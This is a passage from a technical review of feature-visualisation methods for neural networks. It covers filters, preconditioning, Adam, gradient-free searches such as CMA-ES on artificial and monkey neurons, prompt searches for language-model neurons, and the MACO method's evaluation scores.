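size² = ‖d‖² + γ‖∇d‖²

The steepest step under this norm is (Id − γΔ)⁻¹g, where Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of second derivatives. This Sobolev filter multiplies a wave of angular frequency ω by 1/(1 + γω²). For fine waves the factor falls roughly as 1/ω², as it does with scaled Fourier coordinates under plain ascent. A Gaussian filter multiplies the wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which falls much faster. With γ = 1 and σ² = 2, the two filters treat coarse waves almost alike, but for a wave two pixels long, where ω = π, the Sobolev filter keeps about 9% and the Gaussian 0.005%. The Sobolev filter should therefore leave sharper edges but also more noise.

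The edges in the pictures are consistent with this. Baust and colleagues visualised the "king crab" class of VGG19 with 160 steps, 11×11-pixel filters and very slight jitter. The Sobolev filter gave crisper details than the Gaussian in every scheme. The fluid scheme produced only fine details, whereas the elastic and fluid-elastic schemes produced both coarse and fine ones, including people in the background holding the crab. ImageNet's king crab photographs often contain such people, so the classifier may well use them to recognise the crab. If it does, smoothing only the gradient, as the fluid scheme does, missed something the network uses.

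They also ran a numerical test on a related task, feature inversion, which looks for an image that produces the same activations in a layer as a given photograph. They inverted 1,000 photographs using one network's activations and checked whether another network could still classify the results.

| Method | From VGG19, classified by DenseNet121 | From DenseNet121, classified by VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
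| Total variation | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Fluid, Sobolev filter | 43.5% | 4.5% |
| Fluid-elastic, Sobolev filter | 13.8% | 10.4% |

The ranking of the filters reverses between the two networks. Baust and colleagues found the fluid-elastic reconstructions the smoothest and most natural-looking, but on VGG19 these lost most of the information the other classifier needed. All methods ran for 300 steps with the same step size, which may have suited some combinations of filter and network better than others. Even so, the result is a reason not to recommend one filter for all networks based on how its images look.

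### Adam and the 2017 recipe

Plain gradient ascent moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient. Adam, which most current work uses, keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and of the gradient's square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second. If a coordinate's gradient stays steady, this ratio is 1 or −1, so the coordinate moves by the learning rate whatever the gradient's size. Adam in pixel coordinates therefore behaves much like L∞ ascent, which favours high frequencies.

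The choice of which coordinates Adam treats equally makes a large difference. The table shows the direction of the first step in pixels for the earlier two-pixel picture with g = (4, −2).

| Stored as | Plain ascent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Two pixels | (4, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Coarse and fine part, same scale | (4, −2) | (2, 0) |
| Coarse part, and fine part scaled by 0.1 | (1.03, 0.97) | (1.1, 0.9) |

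With plain ascent, the first two rows are the same method, because changing from pixels to coarse and fine parts only rotates the coordinates, which makes WWᵀ the identity. The smoothing comes entirely from the scale factor. With Adam, all three rows differ, because Adam equalises step sizes across whichever coordinates it is given, so using it in pixels and using it in Fourier coordinates are different search methods. The scale factor also acts only once under Adam, so the finest wave in a 224-pixel image moves 112 times more slowly than the coarsest, rather than 12,544 times. The relative sizes of their gradients no longer matter.

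The Fourier transform alone can't create a preference for smooth images under plain ascent. Under Adam, it spreads the change evenly over all waves, and most waves in an image are fine ones. The preference has to come from scale factors, random transformations or some other part of the method. This casts doubt on the explanations given in two recent papers. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), which looks for images that maximise the predicted response of parts of the human visual cortex, attributes its smooth patterns to optimisation in the Fourier domain. Zhu and Cangelosi also optimise the image's Fourier coefficients, and credit this with more natural pictures.

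Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from a method that combines these parts. It stores the image as scaled Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours and runs Adam for 2,560 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step it pads the image by 16 pixels, to keep artefacts away from the edges, then applies the random shifts, rotations and changes of scale described in the previous section. Olah and colleagues thought that decorrelated coordinates gave much better pictures, and sooner, and that adding the transformations improved them further. They also warned that a fair comparison is hard, because the settings that suit one set of coordinates may not suit another.

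Scaled coordinates also helped with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another by matching activations. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* changed only the coordinates, from pixels to a scaled Fourier transform, and got attractive results from a network that had not produced them before. (It also used random transformations, which not every version of style transfer does.) Almost everyone had used networks of the VGG family because other architectures gave poor results, and one explanation was that VGG, being so large, keeps information that other networks discard. The new results show that at least part of the problem was the difficulty of searching for a good image, rather than a limit of the network. Someone who concludes from an ugly feature visualisation that a unit has no clear meaning may be making the same mistake.

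Later papers have kept the coordinates and changed the settings. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) uses Fourier coefficients with a frequency-dependent decay and a sigmoid to visualise a class that an attacker has hidden in a classifier. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) scales the frequencies, corrects the colours, and adds pixel noise that fades to zero over the run. According to the paper, broad features withstand noise better, so they settle first.

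It runs Adam for 2,048 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam moves a coordinate by roughly the learning rate at most per step, so no coefficient can move much further than about 2, which is the learning rate times the number of steps. That product is 25 in the cortical study and 128 in the 2017 recipe. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the coefficients may be on different scales, but they suggest that the searches stop at quite different stages.

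### Faster to the same image, or to a different one

*Feature Visualization* left open whether a preconditioner only speeds up the search, so that a longer search without one would reach the same image, or also changes which local maximum the search reaches. Two small examples show how each could happen. In both, a is the strength of a coarse pattern in the image, b is the strength of a fine one, and f is the unit's activation. The search starts from a blank image, a = b = 0, with a step size of 0.5. The preconditioned version multiplies the gradient by 1 for a and by 0.01 for b.

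The first unit has the activation

f = a − a²/2 + 3b − b²/2

and the gradient (1 − a, 3 − b). Its only peak is at (1, 3), so the best image consists mainly of the fine pattern.

| Search | Steps | Image (a, b) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | (1.00, 3.00) | 5.00 |
| Preconditioned | 10 | (1.00, 0.15) | 0.93 |
| Preconditioned | 1,000 | (1.00, 2.98) | 5.00 |

Each plain step halves the remaining distance to the peak in both coordinates. Each preconditioned step halves it for a but covers only 0.5% of it for b, so after ten steps the preconditioned search shows an almost purely coarse pattern. A researcher who stopped there would describe the unit wrongly, because the fine pattern would appear if the search continued. Stopping early here has the same effect as a penalty on b. Subtracting λb²/2 from f and letting the search finish would give b = 3/(1 + λ), so a λ of about 19 gives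 b = 0.15, the value the preconditioned search reaches after ten steps. After 1,000 steps the equivalent λ is below 0.01.

The second unit has two peaks:

f = exp(−((a − 2)² + b²)/2) + 1.5 exp(−(a² + (b − 2)²)/2)

One hill is close to (2, 0), the coarse pattern, and has a height of about 1.03. The other is close to (0, 2), the fine pattern, and has a height of about 1.52. At the starting point the gradient is (0.27, 0.41). The plain search moves more in the b direction and settles on the fine hill, at about (0.03, 1.97). The preconditioned search takes its first step in the direction (0.27, 0.004) and settles on the coarse hill, at about (1.93, 0.07). More steps would not change either result, because each search has reached a local maximum.

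The plain search does better here by the activation test. But if photographs often contain the coarse pattern and hardly ever the fine one, the unit's response to photographs depends almost entirely on the coarse hill, and the picture with the lower activation describes that response better. This is the strongest argument for using coordinates based on image statistics, but it depends on where the hills are, since nothing in the objective favours the coarse one.

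*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives a related example in which two numbers, x and y, are each adjusted to minimise (z² − 1)², which is lowest at z = 1 and z = −1. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = −0.04, separate searches end at 1 and −1. If each number is instead stored as the sum of a shared part and its own part, every step for x also pulls y in the same direction, and both end at 1 from the same start. Both results minimise the objective equally well, so the difference between them comes only from the coordinates. The paper uses shared coordinates of this kind to keep eyes and other landmarks in the same place across a series of visualisations.

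A researcher can distinguish the two possibilities by continuing from the preconditioned image with plain ascent. Ten more steps bring b to 3.00 for the first unit but leave the image unchanged for the second. Stopping time matters as long as some part of the image is still changing, which a researcher can check by watching the fine detail as the run gets longer. Once the image has stopped changing, only another start or other coordinates can lead to a different hill. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and both cases probably occur in the same run. The layout may have settled early on one hill while the fine texture is still growing.

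Olah and colleagues observed that gradient descent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that plain searches are slow and unfinished. They also observed that a preconditioner with no other regularisers seems to reduce high-frequency patterns. This is weak evidence for selection, because the first unit shows that the same reduction happens when the preconditioner selects nothing and the search has not yet reached the fine detail.

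Newer networks provide evidence that scaling often only delays the noise. Fel and colleagues used the 2017 coordinates to maximise the class scores of a ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches. They made ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged their spectra. The pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do, unlike those from the older networks LeNet and VGG. Fel and colleagues suspect that the scale factors stop working when a network is too deep, and that high frequencies "eventually come through". A preconditioner that only slows the fine waves would behave this way if the network's gradient pushed towards them strongly or steadily enough. Their own method fixes the strength of every wave, which makes it a constraint rather than a preconditioner.

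### Building the image at several resolutions

Starting the search with a small image can also favour coarse patterns. Bladon and Bent optimised an image for the brain's face area, raising the resolution from 64 to 128 to 256 pixels during the run. They then divided the predicted activity of that area by the average over the other areas. The ratio was 13.33, compared with 3.59 for a search at full resolution from the start. Both searches could use all the detail of a 256-pixel image by the end, so the difference came from the path the search took. Bladon and Bent attribute it to the search committing to a global structure before it can add fine texture. The gradual search seems to have reached a different local optimum rather than the same one faster, but ruling out a difference in speed would require a much longer run from the full-resolution start.

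The ratio measures how selectively the image activates the model's face area, which is a form of the activation test. Bladon and Bent also preferred greyscale images for their main comparison, arguing that colour gives the search three times as many coefficients for adding texture that raises the score without looking like a face. They call the greyscale activation a more faithful measure, but this assumes that the texture is not part of what the model has learned about faces, which is the point in dispute.

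Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimise all resolutions at once. They store the image as

x = ½ + ½ tanh(P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄)

where P₁ is a single colour, P₂ a 2×2 image and so on, each enlarged to 224×224 before the addition. The function tanh keeps the pixels in range. P₂₂₄ alone can produce any picture, so the other components exclude nothing. They also add no penalty.

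Splitting the image into components at several resolutions does change WWᵀ. For example, a row of four pixels can be stored as the sum of a one-pixel, a two-pixel and a four-pixel component, with the smaller ones enlarged by repeating their values. All three components can brighten the whole row. A gradient of 1 on every pixel adds up to 4 for the single value of the first component, 2 for each value of the second and 1 for each value of the third, so every pixel moves by 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 times the learning rate. For the coarse pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), the gradient cancels in the first component, and the factor is 2 + 1 = 3. For the stripes (1, −1, 1, −1), it cancels in the first two, and the factor is 1. Coarse patterns therefore grow faster even when all components share one learning rate. Fort and Whitaker write that they lack a complete theory of why their method avoids adversarial patterns.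 This preconditioning seems to explain a good part of it, especially as they use plain stochastic gradient descent and stop after only 100 steps.

The target network is CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors and was trained to give matching pairs similar ones. The method searches for an image whose vector is close to that of a phrase such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Optimising the pixels directly gave the usual noise. Applying random transformations and averaging over several CLIP models gave some structure, and also writing the image as a sum of components at many resolutions gave recognisable scenes. The two transformations, pixel noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels, were essential, but neither they nor the multiple resolutions were enough alone. The finished pictures therefore depend on changes to both the optimisation path and the objective. Some prompts changed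 the objective further. For example, the search added a term for renderings with good lighting and subtracted one for "Optical Character Recognition" to keep written words out of the image.

Fort and Whitaker report that the power spectrum of their images falls as 1/f², as in photographs, and take this as a sign that their method leads to natural solutions. But coordinates that speed up coarse waves would produce a falling spectrum after 100 steps with many networks, so the slope is poor evidence about CLIP in particular. Their reconstructions are more informative, because the search started from only the 512 numbers that CLIP computed for a photograph and recovered the scene's main elements, colours and layout, though fine details varied between runs. The coordinates could not have supplied the content of a particular photograph, so that information must have come from CLIP's numbers.

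They also found that some CLIP models produced much worse pictures than others, for no obvious reason. They accept the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that natural-looking images and adversarial patterns both genuinely predict CLIP's output. If so, the noise from a plain search and the volcano from their search are both true examples of what the network responds to, and the image's coordinates determine which one a person sees.

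## Experiments that change only the search algorithm

Many of the comparisons so far, such as Fort and Whitaker's, changed several parts of the method at once. An experiment can isolate the effect of a stronger search only if it changes the optimiser and keeps the unit, the objective, the possible images and the number of trials the same.

Two neuroscience studies come close to changing only the search algorithm. Researchers recording from a monkey's visual cortex can show an image and count how often a neuron fires, but they can't calculate a gradient. They also have time to show only a few thousand images, and the count varies even when the image is the same, so the choice of algorithm matters a lot. They test algorithms on units of artificial networks first, because trials are easier to run there.

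### Evolving an image without a gradient

Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated a search over codes instead of pixels. Each code is a list of numbers that an image generator turns into a picture. The generator is a learned prior, but every algorithm in the comparison used the same one.

By default, XDream runs a genetic algorithm that repeats four steps. It proposes a set of codes, which are random in the first round. It scores each code by the activation that the resulting image produces, then selects the codes with the best scores. Finally, it recombines them, so that a new code takes some of its numbers from one parent and the rest from another, with a few random changes. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* used XDream to visualise units, with 50 codes per round. It kept the best five and recombined the other 45.

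In Xiao and Kreiman's main example, the target was the "goldfish" output of CaffeNet, and the search ran for 500 rounds of 20 images. The highest activation from 10,000 random ImageNet photographs was 30.67, and the highest from all 1.4 million was 40.55. The evolved image produced an activation of 72.42.

They then replaced the genetic algorithm with two others. Finite-difference search estimates a gradient from how the activation responds to small changes in the code. Natural evolution strategies keep a probability distribution over codes and shift it towards those that produce high activations. The genetic algorithm reached higher activations than either alternative in an early and a middle layer of CaffeNet, but lower activations than both in two late layers of CaffeNet and in the output layer of a newer network, Inception-ResNet-v2.

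The ranking of the algorithms changed when Xiao and Kreiman added simulated noise. They assumed that a good image makes a neuron fire about 20 times and that the count has Poisson noise, so its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The standard deviation is then about 4.5 for one image's count and about 6.3 for the difference between two such counts. A slight change to the code may alter the expected count by less than one, so the estimated gradient is mostly noise. Finite-difference search did worse than the genetic algorithm in all five layers they tested and often found no good image. Natural evolution strategies matched the genetic algorithm in the two output layers and did worse in the other three.

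Xiao and Kreiman conclude that XDream is robust to the choice of algorithm. For units without noise, that seems fair in the sense that several algorithms find images that activate the units strongly. But the algorithms were not equally good, since the differences between them were highly significant and their ranking depended on the layer.

They also kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the random start. Across ten starts per unit, the final activation typically varied by less than 10%, but the images differed in their pixels. The researchers then moved in a straight line from one final code to another and measured the activation along the way. In the late layers, the midpoint activated the unit less than either end. The two images may be separate local maxima, or a curved path of high activation may connect them, and this test can't distinguish the two cases. Either way, a single run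 shows only one of several images that the unit responds to about equally.

### Covariance-matrix adaptation

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, compared many more algorithms. They used a generator with 4,096 numbers per code and gave each algorithm 3,000 images. The units came from several layers of AlexNet and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They scored each run by its activation, as a fraction of the highest activation any algorithm reached for that unit.

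The first round tested 12 gradient-free algorithms with default settings. Covariance-matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) averaged 0.70, a simplified version of it averaged 0.68, and the next best reached 0.35. Particle swarm optimisation, an established method, did no better than random search, which reached 0.14.

CMA-ES describes its current guess by a cloud of codes with centre m, size σ and shape C. In each round it draws candidates

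zᵢ = m + σyᵢ, with yᵢ random and of covariance C

and scores the image for each one. It then moves the centre to a weighted average of the best candidates, with more weight for higher ranks. If the last few moves of the centre pointed the same way, σ grows, and if they cancelled out, σ shrinks. The algorithm also adjusts C. If candidates tend to score well when two of their numbers rise together, the cloud becomes longer in that direction, and later candidates explore it more.

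In a second round, Wang and Ponce compared versions of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm that neuroscientists had been using. They took 70 units from seven layers of AlexNet and ran each algorithm five times per unit at three noise levels. The table gives mean scores. "Strong noise" means noise with a standard deviation of half the response. The Cholesky and diagonal versions store or simplify C to save time. SphereCMA is Wang and Ponce's own algorithm.

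| Algorithm | Early layer, no noise | Output layer, no noise | Output layer, strong noise | All conditions | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 17 |
| CMA-ES | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 97 |
| Cholesky version | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 42 |
| Diagonal version | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 7 |
| SphereCMA | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 25 |

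The comparison slightly favours the newer methods, because Wang and Ponce tuned the Cholesky version and SphereCMA for this task but took the genetic algorithm's settings from an earlier study. Tuning probably does not explain the whole gap, since plain CMA-ES led the first round with its default settings.

The advantage also held for real neurons. Wang and Ponce tested the genetic algorithm and the Cholesky version in two monkeys, mixing the two algorithms' images in one sequence so that a drifting electrode would affect both equally. In the 12 experiments where at least one algorithm raised the firing rate, the final rate was 44% higher on average with the Cholesky version.

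Adapting C was not the reason for the success. A symmetric 4,096×4,096 matrix has about 8.4 million independent entries, too many to determine from 3,000 scores, so by default the algorithm changes C very slowly in this many dimensions. At the end of a run with plain CMA-ES, the largest eigenvalue of C was only 0.3% above the smallest, so the cloud was still practically round.

Wang and Ponce's explanation is that the search takes smaller and smaller steps in the right sense. In this generator the length of a code mainly sets the contrast of the image, and its direction sets the content. Suppose the centre has length M and the candidates lie at a distance r from it in random directions. The angle θ between two candidates is then roughly given by

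cos θ = M² / (M² + r²)

The angle is 90° at the start, when M is zero, and falls to 26° once M reaches three times r, even if r has not changed. Wang and Ponce measured a fall from 90° to 29° within a run, although σ dropped only from 3.0 to 2.3. The candidates therefore become more alike as the code gets longer, and the search goes from broad to fine. SphereCMA produces this change by design. It keeps all codes at one length, leaves C unchanged and reduces the angle on a schedule. It clearly outperformed the other versions without noise, but not with noise.

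These results leave little doubt that a weak search can miss most of the achievable activation. For output units without noise, the genetic algorithm stopped at about a third of the best known value. The results are much weaker evidence on whether a better search gives a truer picture. Wang and Ponce used a measure of perceptual distance to track how images change within a run. To compare algorithms, they show the best images for one unit, "tiger shark", and remark, judging by eye, that those from CMA-ES and its diagonal version arguably contain features of a tiger shark.

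Wang and Ponce note that images with higher contrast usually activate units more, so they start SphereCMA at a code length typical of the end of a successful run. Part of an increase in activation may therefore come from contrast instead of a better pattern. Erhan and colleagues had fixed the norm of the image to rule this out.

The starting images and the generator also affect the results. In monkeys, the searches moved further along directions in which the generator's pictures change most (correlation 0.32). Searches guided by pure noise from the same starting images gave a correlation of about 0.2, so only part of the pattern reflects what the neurons respond to most strongly.

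The ranking of these algorithms doesn't show which optimiser to use when a gradient is available. Estimating the slope for each of 4,096 numbers by finite differences takes more than 4,096 scores, which exceeds Wang and Ponce's whole budget, whereas backpropagation gives all the slopes in one pass. A corresponding test of gradient optimisers would run plain gradient ascent, Adam and L-BFGS (which uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature) on the same network units, in the same coordinates and with the step size tuned for each. *Feature Visualization* compares single search directions, and Baust and colleagues compare smoothing filters, so neither runs this test. It therefore remains unclear how much of the difference between published images comes from the choice of gradient optimiser.

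### Text, where the search is the bottleneck

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁶ possible 12-token prompts. A search can't move between them gradually, as it can between images by making a pixel 1% brighter, because changing a prompt means replacing whole tokens.

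The network turns each token into a vector, but gradient ascent on these vectors usually ends at points that match no real token. Replacing each point with the nearest real token can destroy most of the activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore search only among real tokens. They build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding text that makes a language model produce objectionable content.

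GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. Backpropagation gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. The estimated gain from replacing token a with token b is the slope for b minus the slope for a at that position. This estimate is accurate for small changes, but swapping a token is a large change. Suppose a single number u describes each token and the activation is u − u². At a token with u = 0, the slope is 1. Swapping in a token with u = 0.4 has an estimated gain of 0.4 and a true gain of 0.24. Swapping in one with u = 2 has an estimated gain of 2, but the activation falls by 2. GCG therefore runs the model on a random selection of the promising swaps and keeps the best one.

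Prompts that only maximise activation are gibberish, much as unregularised images are noise. Thompson and colleagues add a penalty for text that the language model finds unlikely:

L = f(t) − λH(t)

Here f is the activation for prompt t, and H is the average cross-entropy, which is lower when the model better predicts each token from the ones before it. No single λ suits every unit, so the algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), keeps eight prompts, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, each prompt produces 32 variants with one token swapped, and for each λ the algorithm keeps the best-scoring of all 256. A prompt can therefore move to a different λ if it scores better there. Every 30 rounds, the algorithm discards all prompts but one to escape from local maxima. In 300 rounds it tries 76,800 variants, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics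 processor.

For one target, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that the language model Pythia-12B would continue with "dog", and banned the word itself from the prompts. The activation here is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of the most likely alternative. The last three columns give L for three of their prompts.

| Prompt | Activation | H | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
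| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −44.1 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −2.1 | −50.1 |
| A similar prompt with fragments of computer code | 4.57 | 8.8 | 3.7 | −4.2 | −83.6 |

Each prompt has the highest score of the three at a different value of λ. Ordinary 12-token passages have an average H of 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as normal. Showing all three prompts, rather than just one, lets readers see how much of the activation depends on unnatural text.

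### How far one run can be trusted

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on a single neuron of Pythia-12B, changing only the random start. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with H below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. The spread is far larger than the roughly 10% that Xiao and Kreiman found for images.

A poor search would also have given a wrong explanation of this neuron. Nearly all prompts with activations above 5 contained phrases such as "for example" or "i.e.", but many unrelated prompts reached activations up to 5. Someone whose only run had stopped at 2.4 might never have noticed the link with examples.

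The successful runs found responses that a dataset would hardly show. The neuron also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and very strongly to combinations such as "ie for example". Anyone can check these findings by typing the phrases. At an ordinary level of fluency (an H of about 4), the prompts also activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 more than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. But the unusual combinations may exploit the circuitry behind the neuron, and they don't reveal the unrelated texts that activate it moderately. A second neuron, in an early layer, remained hard to interpret. EPO's prompts activated it more than the best dataset passage did, but they suggested that it responds to list numbers, words for components and the word "depending", which have no clear connection.

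The advantage over datasets also shrank when Thompson and colleagues required natural text. They picked 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for prompts whose activations aligned with them. Without a limit on H, EPO reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens. With H below 6, the scan did slightly better. They had not tuned EPO's settings systematically, so a better search might change this result. A known weakness is that EPO swaps only one token at a time. Replacing just one token of a two-token word leaves nonsense, so the search rarely reaches a better word that requires changing both.

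### Searching for sparse autoencoder features

The same algorithm works on sparse autoencoder features. In GPT-2 Small, it found prompts that activated features more than any of 24,576 dataset passages of 128 tokens each. That sample has about 3.1 million tokens, less than 1% of what Thompson and colleagues scanned, so part of the advantage may come from the small sample. In the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, most of the prompts it found resembled the dataset text that activates the same feature. For one feature, the dataset examples suggested "something is prohibited", but the prompts were about meetings. We can't tell which interpretation is better without testing them on new text.

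In these experiments, the fluency penalty led the search to start prompts with odd fragments such as "increa". The language model gave these fragments a high probability at the start of a text, so they raised the fluency score even though they had nothing to do with the feature. Putting a fixed opening before the prompt mostly solved the problem.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) compares four search methods, including GCG, EPO and BEAST, on the same sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. BEAST uses no gradient. It extends prompts one token at a time with continuations to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the best 128 prompts after each step. Because the search measures the activation at the last token, it can produce "foo foo foo" for a feature that responds only to the word "foo", even though better context before a single "foo" might have raised the activation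 further.

Cardoso and colleagues had noticed that the starting point strongly affected whether GCG found a good prompt at all, and that parallel runs often ended far apart. Their method, ADAPT, begins with several separate BEAST-style searches that can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt. It then improves the results by swapping tokens, and temporarily stops prompts from one starting group from crowding out those from another. The fluency penalty can start low and rise during the run, which lets the search pass through unnatural text early on. They report that ADAPT consistently beat the other three methods across layers and kinds of feature.

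This supports the view that local maxima are the main obstacle for text. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the search algorithm, because the objectives also differed. EPO spread its prompts over fluency penalty weights from 0.1 to 15, ADAPT used weights of at most 3, and GCG in its original form has no fluency penalty.

*ContextBench* (Graham et al., 2025) tested two extensions of EPO on 102 features of the same model, both of which take some of their text from another model. One regularly uses a large language model to generate variations of the current prompts. The other freezes the tokens with the highest activation and uses a second model to rewrite everything around them. The rewritten prompts should be more fluent, but the words around the frozen tokens then largely reflect what the second model tends to write, so they are weaker evidence of what the feature responds to.

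## Holding the image to the statistics of natural images

Just as a fluency penalty keeps an optimised prompt close to ordinary text, a visualisation can be kept close to natural images by making it match a statistic measured on photographs. The statistic may describe the image itself, such as the average strength of each Fourier component, or the activations that photographs produce inside the network. Both approaches give images that score much better on plausibility than those of the 2017 Fourier method, which combines scaled Fourier coordinates with random transformations. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the unit and how much from the photographs.

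### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues call their method magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO. Two numbers describe each wave in an image: its magnitude r, which is its strength, and its phase φ, which gives the position of its crests. Together they form a Fourier coefficient,

z = r·exp(iφ)

The 2017 method adjusts both. MACO sets each r to its average over natural photographs, such as those in ImageNet, and searches only for the phases:

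φ* = argmax E_T[ s(T(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)))) ]

Here F⁻¹ turns the coefficients back into an image and T is a random transformation. The method halves the number of values to adjust and leaves no penalty weight or scale factor to tune.

The constraint prevents the excess of fine detail that Fel and colleagues had found when they used the 2017 coordinates on a vision transformer.

The search can still change the image a lot by changing the phases. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, −½) contain every wave at the same strength, but the first is a single bright pixel and the second is three bright pixels and a dark one. The magnitudes also determine an image's norm, so the two rows have the same norm, and MACO meets Erhan and colleagues' condition of a fixed norm.

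Fel and colleagues support the choice with psychological experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. This evidence may not be uniform, since the title of one of the five studies they cite, by Guyader and colleagues, describes rapid scene categorisation as "an amplitude-based process".

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the neurons behind a classifier's decision, and describes the method as ensuring that the image stays within the distribution of natural images. That is too strong, because a natural spectrum does not guarantee natural content. A run starts from random phases, so the initial noise already satisfies the constraint. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses MACO to make images that should remove information from a network's input while still looking ordinary to the network. The constraint is also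 too strict to describe photographs, since hardly any photograph has exactly the average strength at every wave. For example, a close-up of a zebra has stronger stripes than average, and a foggy field has weaker ones.

### MACO's scores

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier method on three classifiers: a ViT, its variant FlexiViT, and the convolutional network ResNetV2. For each method and network, they made 500 images, each maximising the logit of one ImageNet class, and computed three scores.

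The plausibility score is the distance to photographs of the class in the network's intermediate layers, so lower is better.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Santurkar and colleagues also used, passes both the visualisations and real photographs through another network, Inception v3, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean activations of the two collections and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices. Lower is again better.

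The transfer score is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. The table gives the average over six such classifiers.

| Network | Method | Plausibility distance | FID | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.68 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1815 | 250.25 | 40% |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.68 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1817 | 257.81 | 40% |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.66 | 91% |
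| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1837 | 318.15 | 38% |

MACO does better in every comparison. Its FID is only 2% to 8% lower, and an FID above 200 usually means the images are still far from photographs. Its lead in transfer is much larger. A high transfer score shows that the image contains something several classifiers respond to. This could be a visible object, but Santurkar and colleagues found that adversarial patterns can also transfer to other networks. An image also scores lower if it shows a quirk that only the network under study has, even though a faithful image should show it.

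Fel and colleagues argue that each score is insufficient on its own, but that the three together give a more complete assessment. They left out methods with a learned prior because such a prior forces the images towards natural ones, which would inevitably improve the FID. The same is true to a lesser degree of MACO, which takes its magnitudes from natural images.

### A higher activation and a less natural image

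The two methods in the comparison also differed in more than how they handled the magnitudes. The Fourier method applied ten random transformations, while MACO applied two, adding slight noise to the image and enlarging a random crop that covered about a quarter of it on average. MACO also has a transparency mask, which fades the parts of the finished image that mattered little during the search. The program builds the mask by averaging the size of each pixel's gradient over the run. The search has to compute these gradients anyway, so the mask adds almost no computation.

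Fel and colleagues removed these additions one after another on FlexiViT, so each MACO row in the table below also lacks everything removed in the rows above it. The plausibility distances are on a different scale from those in the previous table.

| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
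| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the three additions more than doubled the logit, from 5.12 to 11.7, but worsened the plausibility distance from 571.68 to 707.3. The additions constrain the search, which lowers the activation but makes the image more natural. Ranking these versions by activation would put the least plausible one first, so a higher activation does not by itself show that an image is better.

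Relaxing either method improves one measure and worsens the other, but this trade-off does not always hold between methods. Complete MACO has both a higher logit and a better plausibility distance than the Fourier method with its transformations.

The table also shows that fixing the magnitudes achieves little on its own. Without crops, noise and mask, MACO has a slightly better plausibility distance than the bare Fourier method but a worse FID, and it does worse on both than the Fourier method with transformations. MACO's advantage comes from combining the constraint with the transformations. The crops may also cause the repeated fragments that critics of MACO complain about, because if any random quarter of the picture must excite the class unit, the search is pushed to put the animal's features in every quarter.

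The mask accounts for 46 of the 136 points of plausibility that MACO lost, although Fel and colleagues describe its effect on the scores as insignificant. Because the mask fades out some of the picture after the search has finished, part of the plausibility score reflects that fading rather than what the search found.

### What a natural spectrum can hide

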